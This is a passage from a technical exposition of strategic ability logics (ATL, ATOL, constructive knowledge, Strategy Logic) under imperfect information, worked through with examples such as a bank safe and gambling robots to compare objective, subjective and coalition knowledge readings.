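The safe example shows that this second description has the direction reversed. At q1 the objective answer is "yes". From a fresh start that leads to both q1 and q2, a subjective checker returns "no" because no single digit opens the safe in both states. To recover the objective answer, the fresh start must lead only to q1.

The move out of the fresh start must also belong to someone outside the coalition. Maubert and colleagues remark in their 2020 paper that a game with several initial positions reduces to one with a single fresh start, and that it makes no difference which player moves there or how the agents observe it. They assume perfect recall and strategies that need to win only from the designated start. Under these assumptions they are right about observation, because every relevant history begins in the same fresh state. But it does matter which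 player moves, because in their games the player whose turn it is determines the next position. A robber who moved first could choose q1 and then type 0.

### Adjusting the goal

The fresh state adds one step to every path, so both equivalences have an X in front of γ. ATL* allows this. Plain ATL does not, but one can often keep the original goal and label the fresh state so that it does not affect the result.

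| Original goal | Facts in the fresh state | Goal to check there |
|---|---|---|
| G p | p true | G p |
| F p | p false | F p |
| p U r | p true, r false | p U r |
| X p | no restriction | X X p, which requires ATL* |

Because G and F include the present, a wrong label in the fresh state can determine the answer by itself. Maubert and colleagues (2013) did not mention any adjustment, although a goal such as G p needs one. Their games alternate between the two players' positions, so their fresh start adds two steps to each path instead of one.

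No labelling works for φ U φ, because φ would have to be both true and false in the fresh state. This goal only means that φ holds now, so one can check it directly in the original starting states.

For X p, the correct formula in this example is ⟨⟨r⟩⟩X X open. With q0 as the fresh start, it is false at q0, which matches the subjective answer of "no" for X open at q1. Writing a second ability operator, as in ⟨⟨r⟩⟩X⟨⟨r⟩⟩X open, would keep the formula within plain ATL but make it true at q0 on the objective reading. The second operator lets the robber pick a new strategy after the banker has set the code, and thus a different digit for each code.

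In plain ATL, one solution is to have the fresh state lead to copies of q and its look-alikes. An agent can't distinguish two copies exactly when it can't distinguish the originals. Each combination of actions from a copy leads to a final state, labelled *win* if the same actions in the original state would have made p hold next, and *lose* otherwise. The coalition has subjective ability to achieve X p at q if and only if it has objective ability to achieve F win from the fresh state.

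### Nested abilities and several initial states

A fresh start changes the starting states only for the outermost ability operator. If the goal contains another ability operator, the checker evaluates that operator in later states, using the reading the checker was built for.

For example, ⟨⟨r⟩⟩X⟨⟨r⟩⟩X open is true objectively but false subjectively at q0. The robber recognises q0, so a fresh starting state for q0 leads only to q0. An objective checker then still returns "yes" for the shifted formula ⟨⟨r⟩⟩X X⟨⟨r⟩⟩X open, because it also evaluates the inner ability objectively.

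With memoryless strategies, one can instead evaluate the innermost abilities first and replace each with a new label on the states where it holds, as *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* does (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2026). To combine this with a fresh start, one has to run the conversion for every state before adding the label. In the bank-safe game, the robber has the subjective ability to achieve X open only in the state *open*, so only that state gets the label. He cannot reach it from q0 in one step, so the final answer is correctly "no".

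Some tools accept several initial states, so a fresh state may be unnecessary. Jamroga and colleagues obtained subjective answers from MCMAS, a model checker for multi-agent systems, by selecting a particular option and declaring all of the coalition's look-alikes as initial states. But tools and definitions can differ on when a formula holds in a model with several initial states.

Maubert and colleagues require a single strategy to win from all initial positions, whereas He and colleagues count a formula as true in a model if it holds at each initial state separately. Their framework has separate operators for objective and subjective ability. If q1 and q2 are the initial states, the model satisfies the formula for objective ability to open the safe, because the formula holds at both states even though a different digit may work in each. This shows only that the robber knows *de dicto*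 that a winning strategy exists, so under this definition the verifier needs the subjective operator.

### Look-alike states that can never occur

A model may contain states that no course of play can reach. Under the objective reading, these states do not affect the answer as long as the formula contains no nested abilities or knowledge operators, because no outcome path visits them and any uniform strategy for the reachable states extends to them. Under the subjective reading, an unreachable state that is indistinguishable from the actual starting state may also count as a starting state and change the answer.

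Suppose the bank replaces its keypad with one that only lets the banker set the code to 0. The modeller removes the action set1 from q0 but leaves q2 in the model. The table below shows how the subjective answer to "can the robber open the safe?" at q1 in this "one-code game" depends on which states count.

| Game | States that count | Starting states at q1 | Subjective answer |
|---|---|---|---|
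| Original | all | q1, q2 | no |
| Original | reachable from q0 | q1, q2 | no |
| One-code | all | q1, q2 | no |
| One-code | reachable from q0 | q1 | yes |
| Original | reachable from q1 | q1 | yes |

Bulling and Jamroga's 2014 definition gives the "no" in the third row. Their subjective test includes every state of the model that looks like the current one. Their models do not designate an initial state, so there is no state from which to measure reachability. Belardinelli and colleagues do designate one, but they also include every look-alike state, reachable or not.

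He and colleagues instead use models that separate the possible states from those reachable from an initial state, and they define indistinguishability only between reachable states. This gives the "yes" in the fourth row. The restriction suits the compactly described systems they study. If a description uses n Boolean variables, each of the 2ⁿ combinations of values is a possible state, but many may be unreachable. An agent may not even have a legal action in an unreachable state, so it would be odd to require a strategy to win from there.

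The right answer for the one-code game depends on what the robber knows. If he knows how the keypad works, he can rule out q2, and the safe gives the bank no protection; otherwise, he must consider both codes. Reachability is therefore the right criterion for agents who know the rules and the possible initial states. A modeller who wants to represent an agent's ignorance of the rules should do so explicitly, by making the extra state an initial state or by adding a new initial state that leads to it. Otherwise, a definition limited to reachable states will ignore the extra state.

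The last row of the table describes an easy mistake to make. A verifier interested in the situation at the keypad might declare q1 the only initial state of the original game. Then q2 is no longer reachable, although the banker could well have set the code to 1. A checker that counts only reachable states finds a single starting state and reports the objective answer as the subjective one. Keeping q0 as the initial state or declaring both q1 and q2 initial avoids this.

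For goals without nested abilities or knowledge operators, extra starting states can only make the subjective test harder to pass. When it is unclear whether a tool counts all states or only reachable ones, a promise to users is therefore safest if it holds with all states counted, since it then also holds with only reachable states. A claim that an attacker lacks subjective ability is safest if it holds with only reachable states counted, since adding states cannot give the attacker that ability.

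Even some reachable look-alikes may be states that the agents ought to be able to rule out. Jamroga and colleagues found this in TianJi and Castles, two games that researchers often use to test model checkers. The states of these games omit some information about the coalition's earlier actions, so even one step before winning, the players have to consider states that their current strategy could not have led to, including losing ones. Jamroga and colleagues argue that such games are unrealistic because modellers do not usually want to assume that agents forget what they did a few steps ago. A modeller can avoid the problem by recording those actions in the state and letting the agents observe the record.

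## Deciding whose uncertainty counts in a coalition

It is obvious which starting states the subjective test should cover for a single agent, but not for a coalition, because its members see different things. The usual convention is to count every state that at least one member cannot distinguish from the actual one. Other choices are just as coherent and can give different answers about the same coalition in the same state.

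### Picking a plan and carrying it out

The agents who carry out a plan need not be the ones who choose it, as with the garbage-collecting robot and its producer. Jamroga and Ågotnes give the example of a company that hires consultants to work out a production plan for its own staff to carry out.

Let A be the agents who carry out the plan and P the agents who pick it. For a state q and a goal γ, every version of the test requires a uniform strategy s for A such that, for every starting state q′, γ is true on every path in out(q′, s). The versions differ only in which states count as starting states.

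| Reading | q′ counts as a starting state if |
|---|---|
| Objective | q′ is q itself |
| Distributed knowledge | every member of P confuses q′ with q |
| One picker x | x confuses q′ with q |
| Mutual knowledge | at least one member of P confuses q′ with q |
| Common knowledge | a chain of states leads from q to q′, and at each link some member of P confuses the two neighbours |

Distributed knowledge uses the intersection of the relations ∼a, mutual knowledge uses their union, and common knowledge uses the transitive closure of that union. Jamroga and Ågotnes express these versions in formulas with "constructive knowledge" operators. In Maubert and colleagues' framework, the modeller lists the initial situations, so each version is a different list. The fresh-state conversion also works for every version, provided the fresh state leads to exactly that version's starting states.

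Going down the table, the set of starting states can only grow, as long as the single picker x belongs to P. A larger set makes the test harder to pass. For goals without nested abilities, it follows that:

common knowledge ⇒ mutual knowledge ⇒ any one member can pick ⇒ distributed knowledge ⇒ objective ability

If an adviser from outside P can pick a plan, the coalition has objective ability, but such an adviser does not otherwise fit into this chain. The converse also holds for an adviser who sees the whole state.

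Jamroga and Ågotnes illustrate the two ends of the range with a gang of robbers. If the robbers can talk before they act, they can pool what they have seen, which suggests distributed knowledge. If they have to coordinate as they act, each should be able to identify the same plan, know that the others can, know that the others know this, and so on, which suggests common knowledge.

Suppose the code has two digits, and one robber saw the banker enter the first digit while another saw the second. Together they know what to type, but neither could pick the plan alone. If nobody in the gang saw anything, pooling their knowledge does not help, and they have only objective ability.

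Mutual knowledge requires a single plan that every member knows will win, not just a winning plan known to each. Say Ann and Bob want to meet at the station or the café. Both places are open, but Ann has checked only the station and Bob only the café. Ann knows that "both go to the station" works, and Bob knows that "both go to the café" works. If each follows the plan they know to be good, they miss each other. They also have no plan that both know to work. Bob cannot tell whether the station is open, so a plan that sends him there when both places are open also sends him there when the station is closed. Ann has the same problem with the café.

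### Advice from outside

The consultants' example shows how much can depend on how advisers work together. In Jamroga and Ågotnes's model, the market moves from a bad period to one that is good for small firms, then to an oligopoly, and back to the bad period. The company can wait, produce on its own, which succeeds only in the small-firm period, or produce as a subcontractor, which succeeds only in the oligopoly. It cannot tell the three periods apart and has no memory, so its strategy must prescribe the same action in all of them.

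One of the two experts recognises an oligopoly but confuses the other two periods, while the other recognises the bad period but confuses the remaining two. In the small-firm period, neither expert can pick a successful plan for the company, and there is no plan that both know to be successful. But if they pool their information, they can identify the period and tell the company to produce on its own.

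In the bad period, even perfectly informed experts cannot name a plan that works. Producing at once fails, and a company that follows a memoryless strategy of waiting will wait forever. The experts can still help by telling the company to wait one period and then ask them again. The company then chooses a strategy a second time, with new information, which is a different ability from having one plan that works from the start.

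### The gambling robots

Jamroga and Ågotnes compare the group readings in a card game much like Jamroga's from 2003. The environment again deals from an ace, a king and a queen, this time to robots a and b, who see only their own cards. Robot a then keeps its card or exchanges it for the one left in the deck. At the same time, robot b does nothing or changes the ranking. Normally the ace beats both other cards and the king beats the queen. The change makes the queen beat the ace and leaves the rest of the ranking as it was. The robots are a team, and they win if a ends up with the better card.

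The table gives the result of each pair of actions. In "A–K", robot a holds the ace and robot b the king.

| Deal | keep, nothing | keep, change | exchange, nothing | exchange, change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–K | win | win | lose | lose |
| A–Q | win | lose | win | win |
| K–Q | win | win | win | lose |
| K–A | lose | lose | lose | win |
| Q–A | lose | win | lose | lose |
| Q–K | lose | lose | win | win |

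Robot a confuses A–K with A–Q, K–Q with K–A, and Q–A with Q–K. Robot b confuses A–Q with K–Q, K–A with Q–A, and Q–K with A–K. The six deals therefore form a ring in which each deal and the next look the same to one of the robots.

Each deal has at least one winning pair of actions, but no uniform plan wins in all six. The obstacle is robot a's queen. Robot a must keep it if b holds the ace and exchange it if b holds the king, and a cannot see which card b holds. Everything else can be settled in advance: a keeps an ace and exchanges a king, and b changes the ranking only when it holds the ace. This leaves two plans:

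- The keep-queen plan wins in every deal except Q–K.
- The exchange-queen plan wins in every deal except Q–A.

These two plans are enough to work out who can identify a winning plan in each deal.

| Deal | Pooled information | b picks | a picks | Mutual knowledge | Common knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–K | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| A–Q | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| K–Q | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
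| K–A | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Q–A | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Q–K | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Total | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

If the robots pool their information, they know the exact deal, so they can always find a winning plan. Robot b can always find one on its own. With the ace it can rule out Q–K and pick the keep-queen plan, with the king it can rule out Q–A and pick the exchange-queen plan, and with the queen it can pick either. Robot a can pick a plan when it holds the ace or the king, but with the queen it has to consider both Q–A and Q–K.

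Under mutual knowledge, the starting states are the actual deal and its two neighbours in the ring. If the actual deal is A–K, A–Q, K–Q or K–A, these three deals include at most one of Q–A and Q–K, so one of the two plans works for all three. If it is Q–A or Q–K, they include both, and every plan fails. Under common knowledge, every deal in the ring is a starting state, so the answer is always no. The objective answer is also no before the deal, when the environment can still deal any of the six hands.

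Under mutual knowledge, a coalition can have an ability without every member knowing that it does. In A–K the robots have the ability, but robot b cannot rule out Q–K, where they lack it. So both robots know that a certain plan wins, but b does not know that both know it. This cannot happen with a single picker, because the picker has the same starting states in every state it cannot distinguish from the actual one.

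Jamroga and Ågotnes give a different answer for A–K. They say that the robots have no plan that both know will win, and they repeat this when they apply Schobbens's definition and their own logic. Under their rules, the three deals to check are A–K, A–Q and Q–K. In one plan, robot a keeps an ace and exchanges a queen, and robot b does nothing with a king or a queen. In A–K the ace beats the king, in A–Q it beats the queen, and in Q–K robot a swaps its queen for the ace, which beats the king. This plan is uniform and wins in all three deals, so their claim is mistaken.

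The denial was meant to show that a "boss" can sometimes identify a winning plan when the team as a whole cannot. The game does show this, but the boss has to be robot b rather than robot a, and the deal has to be Q–A or Q–K. Robot a can pick a winning plan only in the four deals where the robots have mutual knowledge anyway. This does not affect Jamroga and Ågotnes's definitions, which do not depend on the example.

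### How a new member can take an ability away

Coalition monotonicity fails under mutual knowledge. This is the intuitive property that a coalition can do anything some of its members can do without the rest. A model with two states is enough to show the failure.

Suppose that a lamp is either on forever or off forever, whatever anyone does. Ann can see the lamp, but Bob cannot. The lamp is on, and the goal is F on. Ann alone has the subjective ability to achieve this, because the only starting state she has to consider is the one in which the lamp is already on. Bob adds no new options to the coalition, but because he cannot tell the two states apart, the state in which the lamp is off also counts for the pair. The lamp never comes on from that state, so Ann and Bob together lack the subjective ability to achieve the goal.

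The lamp is a counterexample to ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F p → ⟨⟨A ∪ B⟩⟩F p for subjective ability with the union of the members' doubts, although Bulling and Jamroga write that the formula is valid in all the variants they study, including this one. It is valid for objective ability and for perfect information, because the new members can follow any uniform strategy and every outcome path of the larger coalition is then also an outcome path of the original plan. They mention the formula only in passing, and their comparisons between the readings rest on other formulas.

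Their carriage game shows the same failure when the robots have real choices. If the carriage is at position 2, robot 2 recognises the position and can keep the carriage away from position 0 by pushing at 2 and waiting elsewhere. The carriage can then only stay where it is or move between positions 1 and 2. But robot 1 cannot tell position 2 from position 0, so once it joins the coalition, the plan must also succeed from position 0, where the goal has already failed.

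Under common knowledge, a coalition can even lack an ability that one of its members has alone. When robot b holds the queen in the card game, it can guarantee a win by doing nothing, since no card is worse than a queen under the normal ranking. It knows this and needs no help from a. But the two robots together lack this ability under common knowledge, because their starting states include all six deals.

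Adding agents to A, who carry out the plan, never removes an ability as long as the starting states stay the same. Adding agents to P, who pick the plan, removes starting states under distributed knowledge but can add them under mutual or common knowledge, which is why monotonicity can fail in those two cases. Monotonicity holds for objective ability, for distributed knowledge, and when the same adviser picks the plan for both coalitions.

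The choice of whose uncertainty counts matters for security claims. Suppose that the robber at the keypad forms a coalition with the bribed clerk, who knows the code but cannot type it in. Under the usual convention of mutual knowledge, the pair lacks the subjective ability to open the safe, because the robber's doubt about the code still counts. Taken at face value, this would suggest that the bribe gains the robber nothing. Under distributed knowledge, the pair has the ability, which is what the bank needs to know. Even when a coalition lacks the ability under mutual knowledge, a smaller group within it may have it, so a verifier who relies on that reading has to check every subset of the attackers separately.

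Another solution is to put the conversation into the model. *Model Checking Strategic Abilities in Information-sharing Systems* (Belardinelli, Boureanu and colleagues, 2018) does this for attacks in which an insider secretly helps an outsider defeat an identification scheme. It defines subjective ability with the union of the members' doubts, but its agents can make a private variable visible to another agent of their choice. A clerk modelled this way could reveal the code as a move in the game. The robber could then type the right digit from either starting state, as long as the model gives the clerk time to reveal the code first.

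### Agreeing on one of several plans

Members who follow different winning plans can still fail, as the banker and the robber do if they settle on different codes. This can happen even when it is common knowledge that each plan wins. When the two robots want to bring the carriage to position 1, either can push while the other waits. Both plans succeed from all three positions, so it is common knowledge that both plans win. But if each robot expects the other to push, or both decide to push, the carriage never moves.

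The group readings determine whether the coalition can identify a winning plan, but not how it chooses among several winning plans. Bulling, Jamroga and Popovici, in *Reasoning about Strategic Abilities*, list mechanisms for coordination within teams as a separate line of research.

A verifier can check whether the gap matters in a given model by mixing the plans that pass the test, with each member taking its part from any one of them, and seeing whether every combination also passes. In the card game, every combination passes in all four deals where the robots have mutual knowledge, because the passing plans differ only in choices that do not affect the result from any of the starting states. Under the objective reading, some combinations fail, for instance in K–Q. There "keep, change" and "exchange, nothing" both win, but if robot a follows the second plan and robot b follows the first,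 they play "exchange, change" and lose.

When combinations fail, the plan has to be selected in some other way, such as by convention, by a designer who programs all the agents, or by a leader whom the others follow. Members who pool their information by talking can usually agree on a plan at the same time. The problem is therefore most serious when members cannot talk, which is also when mutual and common knowledge are the natural readings.

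### The case for common knowledge

The subjective test assumes that every member follows the plan. Under mutual knowledge, each member knows that the plan wins if everyone follows it, but may not know whether the others have any reason to follow it.

In the deal A–K, both robots know that the exchange-queen plan wins. But robot b, who holds the king, considers it possible that a holds the queen. In that case a could not rule out Q–A, where the plan fails, and might keep its queen. So b cannot be sure that a will follow the plan, even though a actually holds the ace and can rule out Q–A.

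In A–Q, the exchange-queen plan fails only in Q–A, which is three steps away in the ring. Both robots therefore know that both know that the plan wins, but they do not both know that this is so. The same holds in K–Q for the keep-queen plan. Jamroga and Ågotnes point out that such two-level knowledge gives another reading, between mutual and common knowledge. In this game it holds in two of the six deals. Common knowledge requires every level, so each member can rely on the others knowing the plan, however far anyone takes the reasoning.

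*A Hennessy-Milner Theorem for ATL with Imperfect Information* (Belardinelli, Dima and colleagues, 2020) adopts this requirement and shows that it also has a technical advantage for comparing models by bisimulation. However, the test then has to cover states that every member can rule out. In A–K, robot a sees that it does not hold a king and robot b sees that it does not hold an ace, but K–A still counts as a starting state. The requirement is too strict for agents who run programs from a common designer, since they will follow the plan whether or not they can reconstruct the reasons for it. It suits agents who cannot communicate and must each work out what to do.

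*Model-Checking Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Strategies Based on Common Knowledge is Undecidable* uses "common knowledge" differently, to restrict the strategies themselves. Each agent must make the same choice in all states that the coalition's common knowledge does not rule out. In the card game, both robots would have to ignore their own cards. Only four plans would remain, one for each pair of actions, and each wins in three deals. The keep-queen and exchange-queen plans, which let each robot use what it sees, win in five.

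### A team or a single agent

In other logics, coalition members pool their information throughout the game. Dima, Enea and Guelev study coalitions whose members communicate as they play in *Model-Checking an Alternating-time Temporal Logic with Knowledge, Imperfect Information, Perfect Recall*. This gives members more information than the distributed-knowledge reading, in which they pool what they know once, to pick a plan, and then act on their own observations.

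The difference shows up before the cards are dealt. The robots then have nothing to pool, and no uniform plan wins in all six deals, so they cannot guarantee a win under any of the readings in the first table. But if they keep sharing information during play, each will know both cards after the deal. Robot a will then know what to do with a queen, so the team can guarantee a win from the beginning.

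Bulling, Jamroga and Popovici object that a coalition with one aggregated relation is arguably just a single agent. They cite Ågotnes, Jamroga and Kaźmierczak (2014), who hold in *Multi-agency Is Coordination and (Limited) Communication* that a system meaningfully has several agents only if there are limits on how well they coordinate their actions, their information or both. Robots that always share their cards and choose their actions jointly could just as well be one player who sees both cards and makes both moves.

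The objection applies to logics that use the pooled relation to decide which strategies are uniform. It is much weaker when the relation only fixes the starting states, because each robot's actions still depend on its own card alone. Permanent pooling, which treats the team as one agent, may be accurate for drones with a reliable radio link, but it gives voters or card players who sit apart information they do not have.

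In some systems the choice between the group readings hardly matters. Belardinelli, Boureanu and colleagues define a class of models in which anything an outsider reveals to one coalition member reaches all of them. If the starting state is known and everyone follows a joint plan, two courses of play that look the same to one member look the same to every member. Distributed, mutual and common knowledge therefore coincide among the courses of play that the plan allows. The gambling robots fall outside this class because the environment shows each of them a different card. If it dealt the cards face up, both robots would know the deal, and they could identify a winning plan in each of the six deals on every reading.

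## Writing the property as a logical formula

The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩γ does not show which starting states A's strategy must succeed from, so it can be true under one paper's definition and false under another's. Putting a knowledge operator in front of the formula, read objectively, expresses something weaker than the subjective reading.

### A knowledge operator in front of an ability

Suppose the bank's code is 0 and the robber is at the keypad, in q1. The formula K_r⟨⟨r⟩⟩F open, with the ability read objectively, is true here, but it does not express "the robber knows how to open the safe". K_r requires ⟨⟨r⟩⟩F open to be true in both q1 and q2, but the strategy may differ between the two states. The formula therefore expresses only *de dicto* knowledge. As Dima and colleagues point out, a formula of this form does not imply that the agent knows which strategy to use.

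Jamroga and Ågotnes show that this has an odd consequence. The formula K_r⟨⟨∅⟩⟩X K_r⟨⟨r⟩⟩F open is true at q0, so the robber knows that, whatever anyone does, he will know in the next state that he has a winning strategy, even though he has none at q0.

On the subjective reading, K_a⟨⟨a⟩⟩γ is equivalent to ⟨⟨a⟩⟩γ, because a single agent's strategy must succeed from the same set of starting states in every state the agent cannot tell apart from the current one. On the objective reading, adding K_a does not strengthen the formula enough to express the property.

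It is easy to slip from one reading to the other. In *I Would If I Could*, two robots carry an oxygen tank between a salon, a balcony and Bob's room, and the tank moves only if both go the same way. From the salon, going right leads to Bob's room and going left leads to the balcony, from which going left again leads to Bob's room. Robot 2 can at first only go left. Robot 1 cannot tell the salon from the balcony, and robot 2 cannot tell the salon from Bob's room. The paper defines ability objectively, but two of its claims about the salon hold only on the subjective reading:

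- Robot 1 knows that the robots cannot reach Bob's room in one step. On the paper's definition this is false, because robot 1 considers it possible that they are on the balcony, where "both go left" succeeds.
- After robot 2 gains the ability to go right everywhere, the robots still cannot reach Bob's room in one step. On the paper's definition they can, because "both go right regardless" is uniform and wins from the salon.

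For one-step goals, naming the actions removes the ambiguity. Jamroga and Ågotnes describe a logic, ATEL-A, that can do this. If ⟨type0⟩X open means that the safe will be open next if the robber types 0, the two kinds of knowledge at q1 are:

- K_r(⟨type0⟩X open ∨ ⟨type1⟩X open), which is true: he knows that one of the digits works.
- K_r⟨type0⟩X open ∨ K_r⟨type1⟩X open, which is false: there is no digit that he knows works.

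A five-digit code would need 100,000 disjuncts, and a goal that takes several steps would need one for each strategy.

### Separate modalities and named advisers

The simplest general solution is to use two ability operators. He and his colleagues write ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ᵒ for objective ability and ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ˢ for subjective ability. At q1, ⟨⟨r⟩⟩ᵒF open is true and ⟨⟨r⟩⟩ˢF open is false.

A formula can also contain both the subjective and the objective operator. The formula ⟨⟨r⟩⟩ˢX⟨⟨r⟩⟩ᵒX open is true at q0 because the robber knows that waiting leads to a state where some digit will open the safe. It becomes false if both operators are subjective.

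Two operators are not enough when it matters who chooses the strategy, so the operator in Alternating-time Temporal Observational Logic (ATOL) also specifies who chooses it. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩_K(Γ) γ means that coalition A has a uniform memoryless strategy to enforce γ and that the agents in Γ can identify it. K is the kind of knowledge these agents need, which for a group can be mutual, common or distributed.

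At q1, ⟨⟨r⟩⟩_K(r) F open is false, but ⟨⟨r⟩⟩_K(b) F open is true because the banker b knows the code and could tell the robber what to type.

ATOL offers only a fixed list of such operators. It cannot express the two-level reading from the card game, in which both robots know that both know that a certain plan wins. Jamroga and Ågotnes also find its operators "rather baroque", because each has three parameters.

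### Constructive knowledge

Jamroga and Ågotnes wanted a single ability operator that one could combine freely with knowledge operators. Their solution, Constructive Strategic Logic, evaluates formulas in sets of states instead of single states. For a set Q, let Q′ contain every state that agent a cannot tell apart from some member of Q. The main rules are:

- M, Q ⊨ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩γ if and only if a single uniform strategy for A enforces γ from every state in Q.
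- M, Q ⊨ K_a φ if and only if φ holds in each state of Q′ taken separately.
- M, Q ⊨ 𝕂_a φ if and only if φ holds in Q′ taken as a whole.

The operator 𝕂_a stands for constructive knowledge. The name comes from constructivism in mathematics, which holds that one must find or construct an object to prove that it exists. Here the object is a strategy.

Evaluating a formula at q1 starts with the set {q1}, which both knowledge operators enlarge to {q1, q2}. K_r then evaluates the rest of the formula at each state separately, so K_r⟨⟨r⟩⟩F open is true, with a different digit for each state. 𝕂_r evaluates it at both states together, so 𝕂_r⟨⟨r⟩⟩F open requires one digit for both and is false. Without a knowledge operator, ⟨⟨r⟩⟩F open expresses objective ability.

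One can also nest these operators. At q1, K_r𝕂_b⟨⟨r⟩⟩F open is true, since the robber knows that the banker could name the right digit. But 𝕂_r𝕂_b⟨⟨r⟩⟩F open is false. It would require the robber to identify a digit that the banker knows to be right, because a single strategy must still succeed from both states in {q1, q2}.

The group operators also have constructive versions. If 𝔼 stands for constructive mutual knowledge, the two-level reading that ATOL lacks is 𝔼_A𝔼_A⟨⟨A⟩⟩γ. In a bad period, the two market experts can advise the company c to wait and then ask them again. With 𝔻 for distributed knowledge, this advice is written 𝔻_{1,2}⟨⟨c⟩⟩X 𝔻_{1,2}⟨⟨c⟩⟩F success. Jamroga and Ågotnes prove that their logic can express everything ATOL can and more, and that model checking stays in the same complexity class.

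The drawback is that familiar connectives change their meaning inside 𝕂. Suppose the label code0 is true only in q1 and code1 only in q2. At q1:

- 𝕂_r(code0 ∨ code1) is false, although the robber knows that the code is 0 or 1. A disjunction holds in a set only if one of its parts holds in the whole set.
- 𝕂_r ¬code0 is true, although the code is 0. A negation holds in a set whenever the negated formula fails to hold in the whole set, so this formula means only that the robber does not know that the code is 0.

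The second example violates the principle that whatever one knows is true. Herzig and Troquard objected to the non-standard negation in an early version of this approach. Jamroga and Ågotnes restore the principle by banning formulas in which a negation follows 𝕂 directly or with only conjunctions in between. The logic loses no expressive power because 𝕂_a ¬φ is equivalent to ¬𝕂_a φ. The ban also covers disjunctions, which they define using negation.

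### Strategy Logic

ATL's operator ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ combines two quantifiers, "there is a strategy" and "on every path". Expressing that an agent knows which strategy wins requires a knowledge operator between them, which ATL's syntax does not allow.

Herzig and Troquard use STIT ("seeing to it that"), a logic of agency with one operator for what is possible and another for what an agent's current choice ensures. The formula ◇Kstit_a X light means that agent a has an available choice that a knows will result in light. This is correctly false in the example of the blind agent and the lamp.

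Strategy Logic separates the two steps for whole strategies. He and colleagues use a version with knowledge operators and uniform memoryless strategies. Its main expressions are:

- ∃x φ: there is a strategy x for which φ holds (they write ⟨⟨x⟩⟩ instead of ∃x);
- (r, x)φ: φ holds when agent r follows x;
- (r, ?)φ: φ holds when r is free to act again;
- A ψ: ψ holds on every path that the agents' current strategies allow.

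The position of K_r now determines the meaning:

| Formula | Meaning | At q1 |
|---|---|---|
| ∃x (r, x) A F open | some executable strategy wins | true |
| K_r ∃x (r, x) A F open | the robber knows that one exists | true |
| ∃x (r, x) K_r A F open | the robber knows which one wins | false |

In the last formula, the robber chooses x before K_r introduces q2, so the same digit would have to work for both codes.

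He and colleagues define both ATL readings this way. For a coalition with members a₁ to a_k, they first free all agents and then write:

- objective: ∃x₁ … ∃x_k (a₁, x₁) … (a_k, x_k) A γ
- subjective: ∃x₁ … ∃x_k (a₁, x₁) … (a_k, x_k) E_A A γ

E_A means "every member of coalition A knows that", while A on its own means "on every path" and E on its own means "on some path". Replacing E_A with the operator for common or distributed knowledge gives the other group readings, and replacing it with K_b gives the case in which the banker picks the plan.

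In ATL, a nested strategic operator frees all agents from the outer strategy, which can change whether a formula is true. Suppose the banker and the robber follow "set 0, then type 0" from q0. The formula ⟨⟨b, r⟩⟩X⟨⟨∅⟩⟩X open is false at q0 because the inner operator lets the robber type either digit. It would be true if he were still bound to the outer strategy.

He and colleagues bind only the coalition's members to strategies. Standard Strategy Logic binds every agent to a strategy before evaluating a goal, so the formula would have to require the coalition's plan to work against all strategies of the outsiders. With memoryless strategies, this makes the outsiders too predictable. In the carriage game, consider the goal X pos0 → G pos0, which means "if the carriage is still at position 0 after one step, it stays there forever". If robot 1 always waits, the goal holds against every memoryless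 robot 2, since a robot 2 that waits once at position 0 will always wait there. But in ATL*, robot 2 may wait once and then push, which defeats the plan. Robot 1 cannot achieve the goal by pushing at position 0 either, because robot 2 can push once and then wait.

With perfect recall, binding the agents outside the coalition to uniform strategies excludes none of their possible action sequences. These agents can tell how many rounds have passed, so for any sequence of actions there is a uniform strategy that produces it.

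### Expressive power and readability

The table shows how the four notations express the two kinds of knowledge. The formulas in the middle column are true at q1, and those on the right are false.

| Notation | The robber knows that some strategy wins | The robber knows which strategy wins |
|---|---|---|
| Separate modalities | K_r⟨⟨r⟩⟩ᵒF open | ⟨⟨r⟩⟩ˢF open |
| ATOL | K_r⟨⟨r⟩⟩_K(b) F open | ⟨⟨r⟩⟩_K(r) F open |
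| Constructive knowledge | K_r⟨⟨r⟩⟩F open | 𝕂_r⟨⟨r⟩⟩F open |
| Strategy Logic | K_r ∃x (r, x) A F open | ∃x (r, x) K_r A F open |

The ATOL formula in the middle column works only because the banker sees the whole state, so the strategies he can identify as winning are those that win from the actual state.

Separate modalities are the easiest to read and enough for most specifications, but each new group reading needs another operator. ATOL is convenient for asking who could leak a plan. Constructive knowledge is more flexible and its formulas are almost as short, but a reader who overlooks the difference between K and 𝕂 will mistake one claim for the other.

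Strategy Logic is the longest of the four but also the hardest to misread, because the order of the symbols shows what is fixed and when. A formula can also use the same strategy in several places, which makes it possible to define concepts such as Nash equilibrium. Checking arbitrary Strategy Logic formulas generally takes more computation. A good compromise is to write requirements with ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ᵒ and ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ˢ and define these operators once in Strategy Logic, as He and colleagues do.

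### Uniformity as a comparison of paths

We cannot tell from a single course of play whether a strategy is uniform. If the robber types 0 when the code is 0, he may be following "type 0 regardless" or the impossible "type whatever the code is". We can tell which only by also looking at a course of play in which the code is 1. Uniformity is therefore a hyperproperty, meaning a property that compares several executions. Hyperproperties are common in security, for example in the requirement that secret inputs not affect what an outsider observes.

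Beutner and Finkbeiner (2025), in *Strategy Logic, Imperfect Information, and Hyperproperties*, use this idea to connect two extensions of Strategy Logic. In the first, each strategy variable has an observation relation and ranges only over strategies that are uniform for that relation. In the second, HyperSL, strategies have full information, but formulas can refer to several paths at once. They show how to translate a model and formula of either logic into the other, preserving whether the formula holds in the model.

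To translate from the first logic to HyperSL, they extend the model so that every state has its own combination of labels and records the actions that led to it. They then replace "there is a uniform strategy x" with "there is a strategy x that passes the following test". Take any two paths on which the agent follows x while the others do as they like. For as long as the paths look alike to the agent, its next action must be the same on both:

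(same next action on both paths) W (the paths now look different)

W is the "weak until" operator, which does not require the second part ever to become true. Suppose two paths start in q0, where the robber waits, and the banker sets the code to 0 on one and to 1 on the other. The paths then reach q1 and q2, which look the same to the robber, so he must type the same digit on both. The strategy "type whatever the code is" fails the test at this point, while "type 0 regardless" passes.

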